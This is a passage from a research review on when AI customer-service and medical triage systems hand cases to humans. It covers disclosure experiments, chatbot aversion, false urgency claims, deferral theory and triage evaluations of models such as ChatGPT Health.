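Different kinds of fact are probably involved too. The Würzburg experiment covers ordinary details, such as when a headache started and whether it is worse in the morning, which take some effort to write down but are not shameful. People told the chatbot less. Saying how much one drinks takes only a few words, but the writer may dread the reader's opinion. A machine has an advantage here. Gnewuch and colleagues cite a study by Følstad and colleagues (2018) in which customers worried less about asking a chatbot naive questions because they did not feel judged.

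Neither effect applies to a fact whose importance the patient doesn't see. Ruth was not ashamed of being dizzy, and she might have written "no side effects" to a chatbot, a form or her own doctor, but her doctor might have asked another question. Still, an AI service that misses facts is not necessarily worse than the appointment it replaces, because human interviews miss a lot too. The same 2012 review cites research in which physicians obtained only about half of the medical information considered important in a consultation, and in which older patients left out many symptoms.

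If a clinic tells patients that a physician may read their answers, they might therefore describe a headache more fully but answer less truthfully about alcohol. No experiment described here tested both kinds of fact together, so the size of that trade-off is unknown.

### Telling customers that a human may read their messages

Gnewuch and colleagues tested what happens when people learn that a human is involved in a customer service chat. Their field experiment included 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company over two weeks in February 2019. The customers chatted with "Lisa", which introduced itself as an automated chatbot, but employees answered any message whose purpose the software could not identify with more than 95% confidence. Before the experiment, the company had not told customers about these employees.

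The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive one of two disclosures, both, or neither. The first was a statement in the welcome message that a human colleague would read and answer any question the chatbot could not answer. The second was a notice from the chatbot when an employee took over.

| What customers learned about human involvement | Customers | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat |
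|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,179 | 7.12 | 0.74 |
| Mentioned in the welcome message | 2,326 | 8.75 | 1.03 |
| Announced when an employee stepped in | 2,110 | 7.21 | 1.02 |
| Both | 2,351 | 8.90 | 1.26 |

The sentence in the welcome message made customers' messages about 23% longer. Customers also used more function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, which carry little information. Multiplying the averages suggests that about one of the 1.6 extra words per message was a function word, leaving perhaps 0.6 of a word that might have conveyed a fact.

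The researchers measured the style of customers' messages and did not count the facts in them. In their own example, a customer who expects only a chatbot might write "wrong bill", while one who expects a human might say hello, explain that the monthly bill has just arrived and must be wrong, and ask for help. The second message is much more polite but hardly more informative. In Daniel's case, an agent needed a specific fact, the date of his phone call. Customers' problems were also no more likely to be resolved when the company disclosed the human involvement, another reason to doubt that the longer messages contained much more useful information.

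In an online experiment, the researchers gave 288 people the same invented problem, an unexpectedly high phone bill. Average message length rose from 7.11 words with no disclosure of human involvement to 9.02 with the welcome message, 10.61 with the announcement and 12.26 with both. Participants who learned of human involvement also cared more about making a good impression. On a seven-point scale, this concern averaged 2.74 without disclosure and 3.66 with the welcome message alone, and it statistically explained part of the change in writing style. The same kind of concern could make a patient hide their drinking, so the result is some evidence for the trade-off facing the clinic.

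Disclosure gave employees more work, which the researchers estimate raised the company's cost of human involvement by 38 to 70%. They attribute the extra work largely to the chatbot's difficulty with longer, more natural messages, which it passed to employees more often. Modern language models understand full sentences easily, so that part of the cost has probably shrunk.

But message length cannot be the whole explanation. Customers who learned of the employee only at the hand-off wrote messages of almost the usual length, yet employees sent them about as many replies as customers who had known from the start. Some customers may have kept talking once they knew a person was there. Only 3.3% of chats included an explicit request for an employee, but these requests were more common when the welcome message had mentioned a colleague. Telling users that a human is available can therefore raise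 the number of flags even when their cases are no more unusual.

### Asking for the missing facts

Reis and colleagues recommend that developers show users examples of good symptom descriptions and program the AI to ask for missing details. The advice about examples follows sensibly from their findings but remains a proposal. The evidence for follow-up questions is much stronger.

That evidence comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of an AI agent. The users described their own symptoms, which makes the study more realistic than either the Würzburg or the Oxford experiment. One version let the user lead the conversation. Two worked through the standard medical history questions, such as when a symptom began, where it is and what makes it worse. One of these asked every question, and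 the other could skip irrelevant ones. The last two versions chose their own questions, and one offered possible diagnoses along the way while the other offered them only at the end.

The researchers compared the agents' suggestions with diagnoses that participants had received from a clinician. The four versions that sought more information were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that left the user in charge, and each of the four was more accurate than that version. The right diagnosis was among the top five suggestions in 77.5% of cases when the agent used standard questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. So a service may not need a perfect script if it interviews the user.

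The study measured diagnosis, not the decision about who needs a human. A patient may reach a physician in time or too late whether or not the right diagnosis is on the list. The accuracy figures also cover only people who had seen a clinician and reported the result. Still, an interview that improves diagnosis must usually have brought out important facts, which a service could also use to decide when to escalate.

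Breda and colleagues also gave the transcripts to clinicians, who had to list possible diagnoses without speaking to the participants. The AI's lists were more accurate, so a physician who takes over a case may add little unless they also question the patient.

Instructing a model to ask questions first is easier than building a new agent, but it may not bring out the decisive fact. Hua and colleagues gave three current models such an instruction and tested them on four scripted cases, without human users. In one case, the patient blames vomiting on food poisoning and only later mentions having diabetes and missing an insulin injection. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply without the instruction, and one did with it.

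Interviews of this kind also begin with a complaint, and the Fitbit users' symptoms gave the agent something to ask about. Ruth had come only for more tablets, so a service would have to ask about specific symptoms itself, with questions like those about bleeding in the Utah memorandum.

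## Experiments on how customers choose between a chatbot and a person

Many customers would rather not talk to a chatbot. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A customer who wants a human from the start has a reason to report a routine case as unusual.

Kagan and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on this choice, published as *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*. They began by asking 400 people in the United States, half in 2022 and half in 2023, to recall a recent customer service episode with either a chatbot or a live agent. The chatbots resolved 34% of requests in the first wave and 42% in the second, against about 79% and 87% for live agents. But 77% to 79% of chatbot users waited less than a minute for service, compared with 24%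 to 33% of people who dealt with a live agent.

These figures don't show how much better humans are at the same job, because customers may bring different problems to humans than to chatbots. The survey predates most of today's AI service agents, so the chatbots' success rate is probably out of date. The reasons people gave for their preferences may be less so. In the second wave, 70% generally preferred live agents, mostly because live agents could handle more complicated requests. Only 16% of respondents preferred live agents because they liked dealing with a human.

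### Choosing the slower route

A customer who only wants to save time can compare the wait for a live agent with this sum:

*expected time with the chatbot = time spent with it + chance that it fails × extra time then needed with a live agent*

Suppose the chatbot takes 2 minutes and fails 40% of the time, and after a failure the customer needs another 8 minutes to queue for an agent and get an answer. Starting with the chatbot then takes an average of 2 + 0.4 × 8, or 5.2 minutes, which is faster than going straight to an agent if that takes 6 minutes.

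In choices like this one, many participants in the experiments turned down the option that was faster on average. That can be reasonable. The chatbot averages 5.2 minutes, but each customer finishes in either 2 minutes or 10, so someone with a meeting in 7 minutes would be wise to choose the person, who takes a certain 6.

In the first experiment, 597 participants each made 33 choices between two routes. On the one-stage route, they waited in line and then received service that always worked. On the two-stage route, service began at once but could fail, in which case they had to wait in line for a second server. In a typical choice between routes with the same average time, the one-stage route took 40 seconds and the two-stage route took either 20 or 60, with equal probability. Participants had to sit through three of their choices in real time before they were paid, which gave them a reason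 to choose carefully.

The choices came in sets of 11 that varied the chatbot's success rate, its speed, or the wait after it failed. In each set, the one-stage route was faster on average in five choices, the two-stage route was faster in five, and the two tied in one. Someone minimising time would therefore pick the two-stage route about 5.5 times out of 11.

### Uncertainty, transfers and algorithms

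A customer could avoid the chatbot because the wait is uncertain, because they may have to start again with someone else, or because it is a machine. Kagan and colleagues separated these three reasons by randomly assigning participants to one of three versions of the experiment.

| Names of the two routes | Two-stage route | What could put people off it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always goes through both stages | The transfer |
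| None | May end after the first stage | The transfer and the uncertainty |
| "Live Agent" and "Chatbot" | May end after the first stage | The transfer, the uncertainty and the algorithm |

Even when the options had no names and involved no uncertainty, participants chose the two-stage route only about 4.5 times out of 11 when waits were short and 4.3 times when the researchers doubled them. The researchers call this transfer aversion, but part of it may have been a dislike of pressing keys. Participants had to respond to prompts during service but not while in line, and in two of the three evenly matched choices with short waits, the two-stage route involved 30 seconds of service, compared with 20 for the alternative. The researchers' estimates suggest that people minded a second of service about a quarter more than a second in line.

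Uncertainty reduced use of the two-stage route considerably further. Kagan and colleagues call the combined effect gatekeeper aversion, a reluctance to deal with an imperfect first stage that may pass the customer on to an expert. It appeared even when participants did not know that one route represented a chatbot.

Identifying the chatbot as a chatbot made much less difference. It had no detectable effect when waits were short, and when waits were long it reduced use by an amount that was barely statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.046). In two preliminary tests where a human and a chatbot offered identical service, about half the participants chose the human (56 of 113 and 49 of 100). Samples this small might not reveal a bias of several percentage points, but the results rule out a strong dislike of the chatbot itself, at least in this setting.

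In a third experiment, use of the chatbot fell by about 7 percentage points when research assistants played the live agents in an actual chat. It fell by about 10 points in another version, where participants held down a button while the live agent served them but pressed keys in response to the chatbot's prompts. The second result is weaker evidence of a dislike of algorithms, because people may have found it easier to hold down a button. In a check without the chatbot and agent labels, 31% of people thought holding the button felt more like dealing with a human and 27% thought the prompts did, so holding the button hardly suggested a person by itself.

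The waits in these experiments lasted seconds, while real ones last minutes. Doubling the waits in the first experiment lowered chatbot use by an average of 4.4 percentage points, so real customers could well be more reluctant to use a chatbot than the participants were. Real transfers can also take more time and effort, because customers may have to explain their problem twice, which no participant had to do. In the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues found that when a human took over a request beyond the AI's abilities, the chat lasted 40.8% longer than a comparable chat that a human had handled throughout. Some of real customers' apparent aversion to chatbots may be an accurate guess about the time and effort a transfer will take.

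### Getting customers to try the chatbot

If gatekeeper aversion is the main obstacle, a company can reduce it without improving the chatbot's answers. Kagan and colleagues tested two ways to do this in a second experiment, which offered the same choices but presented them differently.

Showing participants the average total time for each route raised chatbot use by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long but had no detectable effect when they were short. The researchers also compared a chatbot that admitted when it could not resolve a request with one that always suggested an answer, right or wrong. Admitting failure raised use by 5 to 10 points in many of the short-wait choices but made no clear difference in the long-wait ones. The researchers think people pay more attention to how a chatbot behaves when little time is at stake, and more to efficiency when a lot is.

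Faster access to an agent after the chatbot fails should also help, since participants chose the chatbot more often as that later wait became shorter. Using all the choices, the researchers estimated that people minded a second of delay after a failure about 23% more than a second on the one-stage route. Showing average times reduced this penalty to about 15%. In the example above, a 23% penalty on the later minutes raises the chatbot's 5.2 minutes to the equivalent of 5.9, which almost cancels its advantage over the 6-minute agent.

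Letting customers keep their place in line would help far more. If time with the chatbot counts towards the queue, as in the system Oshrat and colleagues describe, a customer whose chatbot fails after 2 minutes needs only another 4. The worst case is 6 minutes, the same as going straight to an agent, and the average falls to 3.6. The customer no longer risks losing time, but may still dislike the transfer.

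Kagan and colleagues used their estimates to model how many staff a company would need. Their baseline was a service with a chatbot that always guesses, no information about average times, and a single queue for agents. Reducing the wait after a chatbot failure to 90% of the wait for customers who chose an agent directly saved at most 11.5% to 14.7% of staffing costs, depending on the chatbot's success rate. With all three remedies, the saving peaked at 19.7%, for a moderately busy service whose chatbot resolves half of all requests. Savings are smaller when the queue is very short, because most customers go straight to an agent whatever the company does, and when it is very long, because most already try the chatbot.

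The 19.7% saving appears in the 2025 preprint and comes from a model built on choices about waits of seconds. The abstract of the published version mentions neither the remedies nor the saving. Instead, it describes an illustrative case in which a company that ignores customers' aversion invests in the wrong technology and staffing levels and ends up with higher costs. Both versions include the basic finding about gatekeeper aversion, which is much more secure than the saving.

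The model also assumes that customers reach a human whenever the chatbot fails. But a chatbot can report only the failures it detects, and nothing in Ruth's answers indicated one. So if a company persuades more people to start with the AI, some of the staff time it saves may come from unusual cases that a human should have seen.

### A motive for gaming

Participants in these experiments could choose a live agent, so they had no reason to lie. Real customers often lack that choice. Among the chatbot users in the survey, 73% in the first wave and 61% in the second said the company had not offered them a choice of support options. A customer in that position who dislikes the gatekeeper has a motive to report a late parcel as a dispute, and deterring them would take a longer wait than if they cared only about time. The experiments suggest that this motive is common but don't show how often people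 act on it.

Some customers prefer a chatbot to a person. *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying 'embarrassing' products online* (Roddel, 2025) describes University of Notre Dame research that found this preference for purchases such as diarrhoea medicine and acne cream, even when people are shopping alone at home. These customers would have a motive to leave something out to avoid being handed off to a person.

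### Lying for faster service

No published experiment seems to have let customers misdescribe a problem to a chatbot in order to reach a person. In the closest experiments, people who lie get faster service.

For Lund University's *Truth-Telling in a Priority Pricing Mechanism*, Prakriti Thami, a doctoral researcher in economics, asked 696 people to book a simulated appointment and state whether their need was urgent, which only they knew. About 46% of those with non-urgent needs overstated them when all appointments were free, compared with 27% when there was a fee for claiming urgency.

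Neither rate would apply directly to a live service, where people have real problems and may not know what to say to get priority. But even at the lower rate, the 9,600 routine users in the earlier example would raise 2,592 false flags, compared with 240 genuine ones. If there is a fee, honest people with urgent needs also have to pay it. In Thami's model, a fee makes customers better off overall only if enough of them would otherwise have lied.

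Under the fee, people who believed that others were truthful were more likely to tell the truth themselves. Lund University suggests that public awareness campaigns could therefore make such a system work better. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because people who lie may assume that everyone else does too. Thami also told participants, at random, either that most others in their group were likely to be truthful or that most were not, and the fee worked about equally well whichever they were told.

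Waiting time may have less effect on lying than the theory suggests. *On Customer (Dis-)Honesty in Unobservable Queues* reports controlled experiments in which people could make false claims to get served sooner. Participants were averse to lying, and how much they lied depended on the rules that turned claims into priority, not on changes in waiting times. If the same is true of a chat queue, hiring more agents would shorten the wait but wouldn't by itself make users more honest when they flag their case as unusual.

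The researchers then worked out the manager's best policy when people dislike both waiting and lying. Under some conditions, the manager should believe every claim. Under others, it can help to move some of the people who claim no priority into the priority queue anyway, which rewards honesty much as the lottery in Erlanson and Kleiner's scheme does.

In *Honesty in the digital age*, Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2020) found that people cheated about three times as much when they interacted with a machine as with a person, and giving the machine human features made no difference. With a person, they were especially reluctant to report unlikely results that might look suspicious. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), however, cites experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that signalled awareness of the situation than when they were alone, even though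 it could not intervene. A chatbot that mentions the customer's parcel and its delivery date before asking about the problem might therefore receive fewer invented disputes, although nobody appears to have tested this.

Cohn and colleagues also found that dishonest people preferred to deal with a machine when they could cheat. This probably applies more to patients who want to avoid a physician than to customers who want an agent. A customer who invents a dispute to reach an agent soon has to explain it to a person, but a patient who hides a side effect to get a prescription renewed may never have to face anyone. An AI renewal service could therefore attract more patients with something to hide than a doctor's office does.

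## Tests of whether models notice an unusual case without being told

If a user doesn't flag a case as unusual, the model can still decide to hand it to a human. The most direct signal is a pattern in the text that clinicians or company policy treat as a warning, such as chest pain with breathlessness. The model can also defer when it has low confidence in its answer, or when the case is unlike those it learned from, since mistakes are more likely on unfamiliar cases. All of these signals depend on what the user wrote, unlike outside records and measurements.

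### When a model should pass a case on

The theory began with software that could decline to answer. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces it to Chow's 1970 analysis of the trade-off between errors and refusals. Later researchers replaced the refusal with a hand-off to an expert, who can also be wrong. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, give the standard version, in which the model answers only if it is at least as likely to be right as the best available expert. If Saketos and colleagues' deferral rule also allows for human error, the model should pass a case on when:

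*chance the model is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > chance the human is wrong × cost of a wrong answer + cost of the human's time*

Suppose again that a wrong answer does as much harm as losing 100 minutes of staff time, and that a human takes 10 minutes per case and is wrong 5% of the time. Handing a case to a human then loses the equivalent of 15 minutes on average, 10 in staff time and 5 from errors, so the model should hand over any case where its own chance of error is above 15%.

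The rule fails if the model is overconfident. If it reports 95% confidence on a group of cases but gets only 70% of them right, the service calculates an expected loss of 5 minutes per case, escalates none of them, and loses an average of 30. Developers can often correct this by comparing the model's confidence with its results, provided somebody finds out which answers were wrong.

A missing fact is harder to handle. Suppose 1,000 patients submit the same clean renewal form as Ruth, and 10 of them have a side effect they didn't mention. A model that approves every renewal with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 99% of the time. The expected loss is 1 minute per case, so the rule escalates none of the 1,000, not even the 10 that needed a physician. No other threshold would separate those 10 from the rest, because the forms are identical.

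Another question might bring out the problem. If an automated question about dizziness does so in 8 of the 10 patients, the service saves 85 minutes on each, or 680 in total. Each of the other patients who answers "yes" takes 15 minutes, so the question saves time overall as long as no more than 45 of them do.

Models often recommend care before asking for more information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that reveal a patient's information in stages. When the right next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of answers made that their main message, even though the models had instructions to be brief, safe and action-oriented. In one example, a user writes only that they feel dizzy. ChatGPT-5.5 replied with advice to sit down, a long list of emergency signs and several possible causes, and put its questions at the end. The 33.5% therefore probably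 understates how often answers included a question, but a dizzy user may not read far enough to see it.

Models may also give too little weight to later facts. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that in triage tests that reveal a case step by step, models stay too close to the patient's first complaint. Those patients come with a symptom, whereas someone renewing a prescription starts with a request for tablets, which is an even less helpful anchor.

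### The ChatGPT Health test

Models also miss emergencies when they have all the facts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service within days of its January 2026 launch. The researchers, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 scenarios across 21 clinical fields. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs.

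They ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance, and whether family or friends had played the symptoms down. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes had one correct answer, and half had two acceptable ones.

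When only one level of urgency was correct, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93.0% of responses for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% for those who should see one within 48 hours, but only 35.2% for patients who could stay at home and 48.4% for emergencies. In the other 33 of the 64 emergency responses, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

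Those 64 responses came from only four vignettes, which covered a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health identified the asthma patient's slightly high carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but gave it too little weight, treating the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

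In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart, all 128 responses correctly sent the patient to the emergency department. The researchers suggest that the software recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how a condition is developing. That is plausible, but two conditions are weak evidence.

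Relatives' reassurance changed the models' responses, but seldom dangerously. In the borderline vignettes, it raised the share of responses that departed from the usual recommendation from 8 in 240 to 32 in 240, and physicians would have accepted 30 of those 32. The researchers say most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was only 21 of 40. The reassurance had no significant effect on vignettes with a single right answer.

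ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to a US suicide and crisis helpline, offers a more direct hand-off to a person. The researchers tested it with 14 vignettes based on seven scenarios in which patients reported suicidal thoughts, and it appeared for only 4 of them. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal results, although the patient's risk was the same. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. Because irrelevant test results can stop the banner from appearing, it is a poor substitute for a user's own request for help.

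### Objections and retests

The journal's *Peer Review File* for the study contains several of the main objections. One reviewer noted that the study included few emergencies and argued that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because most of the variations hardly changed the answers. Another doubted that the vignettes resembled what consumers write, and thought people in a true emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance. The researchers replied that the service is available at all hours and doesn't turn emergencies away. They also argued that real users' incomplete messages were unlikely to produce better results than tidy vignettes.

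That last argument is only partly convincing, because the test also forbade clarifying questions, which made it harder. OpenAI told the medical publication Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

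| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | One of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With the original vignettes, models did slightly worse when they gave free-text answers to patient-style messages than in the exam format. An earlier version of this paper found that models judged urgency better from patient-style messages, but it used 17 of the researchers' own scenarios. The researchers no longer claim that natural conversation generally corrects triage failures.

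The 50% overstates the danger. The judges classed the advice in every miss as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The four-point scale has no level for "today", so the judges put this advice one level too low. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe. The same physician disagreed that the asthma case, which accounted for most of ChatGPT Health's original errors, had to go to the emergency department.

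About 60% of all free-text answers to patient-style messages made escalation depend on something the model didn't know. This is often good medical practice in a chat, but in a service that routes cases by self-report, it makes the patient responsible again for reporting that their case is unusual, because they have to take a reading, interpret it and come back.

Tests in other fields suggest that newer models still miss some serious cases, though usually fewer than half. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

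*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found under-triage in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Every chatbot leaned towards caution, and 97.1% of all errors were over-triage. But the user messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision, and few patients write that way, especially in a crisis.

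Models can also recognise the problem and still hand the user off badly. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

### A test of 772 simulated patients

*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) tested an assistant from the health technology company Verily that interviews patients before recommending a level of care. The assistant ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The 772 invented cases came from a standard book of telephone triage protocols for nurses. In each case, a simulated user answered the assistant's questions from a full case description and revealed details only when asked. The assistant also received a medical history. Panels of five physicians, who did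 not see the assistant's recommendations, judged whether each case needed immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care.

The assistant under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%) and 56 of 305 non-urgent cases (18.4%). It over-triaged 11.0% of the cases where that was possible. Verily had set limits of 5%, 15% and 30% for these rates in advance, so the assistant met only the over-triage limit. The result is more credible because a company has little reason to report that its own product missed two limits unless it did.

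Disagreement among physicians explains much of the under-triage. The assistant missed 3 of the 312 cases (1.0%) that all five physicians agreed were urgent, and 25 of the other 94 urgent cases (27%), where the physicians disagreed or at least one gave no usable rating. Some of those 25 may not have been mistakes. But a second opinion is most useful in borderline cases, and the assistant kept about a quarter of them away from immediate care.

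The gap between 6.9% and ChatGPT Health's 52% is weak evidence of which product is safer, because much of it comes from the choice of emergencies. If Ramaswamy and colleagues had counted their four textbook emergencies with the other two conditions, ChatGPT Health's figure would have been 33 of 192, or 17%.

The scales also differ. ChatGPT Health had to distinguish going to the emergency department from seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, while Verily's top level included other urgent-care settings. Advice to be seen the same day could therefore count as correct in one test and wrong in the other. Verily's assistant could also ask questions, whereas ChatGPT Health had to answer from a single message. The right answers came from guidelines in one study and a vote in the other.

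Under-triage rates also depend on how under-triage is defined. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the study with the lowest rate may have used a stricter definition based on harm.

The 6.9% figure is probably optimistic for real patients. Verily's simulated users had the relevant facts and gave them when asked, but Bean and colleagues found that people often leave such facts out. The cases also came from protocols that describe known warning signs, so they test whether a model recognizes dangers that are already documented.

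### Low confidence and unfamiliar cases

A confidence threshold would have caught few of these errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked ChatGPT Health to state its confidence with every recommendation. According to the *Peer Review File*, confidence averaged 79.3% for correct recommendations and 76.1% for incorrect ones. Among responses to the same vignette, confidence didn't predict accuracy, and the researchers concluded that it was uninformative.

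The raw gap is more relevant to deferral, because a service has to choose between different patients rather than between 16 versions of one. But that gap is only 3.2 points, which is small when scores typically vary by about 8 points either way. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen right answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 61% of the time.

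That percentage is the AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every member of one group scores above every member of the other.

The psychiatric chatbots' confidence ratings were even less useful. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each answer, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A service that passed cases to a human only when confidence was lower would have passed on none of these 23.

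Developers can estimate uncertainty in other ways, for example by running several models and checking whether they agree. Doku proves that, for any such measure, raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases the system keeps, provided that the system is no more accurate on the cases it newly escalates than on those that remain. That condition can fail when circumstances change.

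In one of Doku's tests, a film-recommendation system measured confidence by how much data it had. This works when the problem is a lack of data, as with a new user, but it failed when people's tastes had changed, because the system had plenty of data about what they used to like. By one measure, it then did no better than passing on cases at random. Disagreement between models was a better signal but didn't fully solve the problem. A medical service could have the same problem if it relied on years of old records for a patient whose health had recently changed.

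Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise exceptions directly. Doku did this for a film recommendation system, defining exceptions as cases where the system's predictions had been badly wrong. The classifier's AUC fell from about 0.71 on the training data to between 0.61 and 0.62 on new data from changed conditions. Film ratings are very different from medicine, but the reason for the drop probably applies there too. Cases that were exceptional for last year's model and users may be routine now, and vice versa.

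### Unusual symptoms and rare diseases

Heart attacks in women are a common worry because women are somewhat more likely than men to have symptoms besides chest pain, such as nausea or breathlessness. *AI Symptom Checkers Show Sex Bias in Emergency Triage* (Yesil, 2026) describes an exploratory audit of three consumer symptom checkers, Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI. For identical symptoms, including those of a heart attack, changing the patient's sex changed the urgency rating and the order of possible diagnoses. Yesil doesn't report how large the differences were.

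Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of patients' sex or race on ChatGPT Health's triage, but their test could have missed a substantial one. The results were compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

Both studies kept the symptoms the same and changed only the description of the patient. This tests bias well, but it doesn't show whether a model recognises a heart attack that begins with nausea and exhaustion. Basu, a columnist, describes the problem well, arguing that AI triage can find someone at risk of a heart attack and still fail a woman who says only that she is "just off", but this is an argument rather than a test result.

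The best evidence on unusual presentations comes from the models' explanations. In the missed psychiatric emergencies, chatbots often recognised that a patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves, but justified a slower response by noting that a standard marker, such as active suicidal intent or current violence, was absent. ChatGPT Health reasoned similarly about the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. In both cases, the models seem to have treated the absence of a typical sign as evidence of safety, which is a mistake when the emergency itself is atypical.

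None of these triage tests reports separate results for rare diseases, so any conclusion about them has to come from theory. Doku's distinction suggests that a rare disease should be fairly easy to defer to a human when it looks rare. If a patient names an obscure diagnosis or describes a strange combination of symptoms, the model has seen few similar cases, and a measure of unfamiliarity can detect that. But a rare disease that begins with tiredness and headaches resembles many ordinary complaints. The model would probably be confident, and it would be right for most people who write the same message.

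### What measurements and records add

Emergency departments have an advantage over a chat service because a nurse can take the patient's pulse and blood pressure, which a model may use along with the patient's account. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) combined four studies of AI triage in adult emergency departments and found a pooled AUC of 0.874 for identifying patients who would need critical care or deteriorate. This means the model would give a randomly chosen patient with one of those outcomes a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without one about 87% of the time. The studies varied a good deal, and a new one might plausibly find an AUC anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922.

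The number of patients a service would miss depends on the score at which it calls a physician, so an AUC alone doesn't show it. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.874, catching 90% of the patients who deteriorate would mean false alarms for about 37% of the others. Limiting false alarms to 10% of the others would reduce the share caught to about 63%. An emergency department may accept the first option, but in a service where unusual cases are rare, the false alarms would far outnumber the real cases in the queue.

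Ashour and El-Banna also projected, under various assumptions, that for every 10,000 emergency visits AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and cause 45 to 120 more needless escalations. There is also some evidence from practice. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, describes a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses identified patients needing critical care more accurately with an AI tool, and patients moved through the department faster.

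A model can reach a similar AUC without measurements. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested models that assign a probability to each level of urgency. Given only age and similar details, the main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best one recognised emergencies with an AUC of 0.87. The two studies predict different things for different people, so the similar AUCs don't show that a questionnaire works as well as a nurse's measurements. For Bontrup's 10,000 real-world cases, the verdicts used for comparison also came from an existing algorithm, which can miss the same things as a model. With a 5% error margin, the best model could decide for about half of users whether they had an emergency. The rest would need more questions, but a user who wrongly answered "no" about a warning sign might not be asked any.

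In the ChatGPT Health test, adding findings such as laboratory results prevented many needless hand-offs but did not help to find emergencies. Overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly because over-triage of patients who could stay at home fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. For example, a negative throat swab stopped the software from sending a patient with a mild sore throat to a doctor. In emergencies, under-triage was 46.9% without the findings and 56.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

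Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a clearer benefit from including measurements in serious cases. When their six models gave free-text answers to patient-style messages, the judges recorded 103 instances of under-triage for vignettes with symptoms alone and 34 for those with measurements. The effect of measurements probably depends on what they show. A plainly dangerous reading prompts escalation, while a normal or slightly abnormal one can lead a model to under-triage a patient who is getting worse.

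Information in a patient's record can also mislead a model. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes research at UT Southwestern Medical Center. The researchers paired real emergency patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked AI models which patient to see first, then changed one detail in the record. Adding a stigmatising label moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue. A service that connects its AI to full health records may therefore catch more patients like Ruth but still do worse for patients whose records carry such a label.

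### Customer conversations that are going wrong

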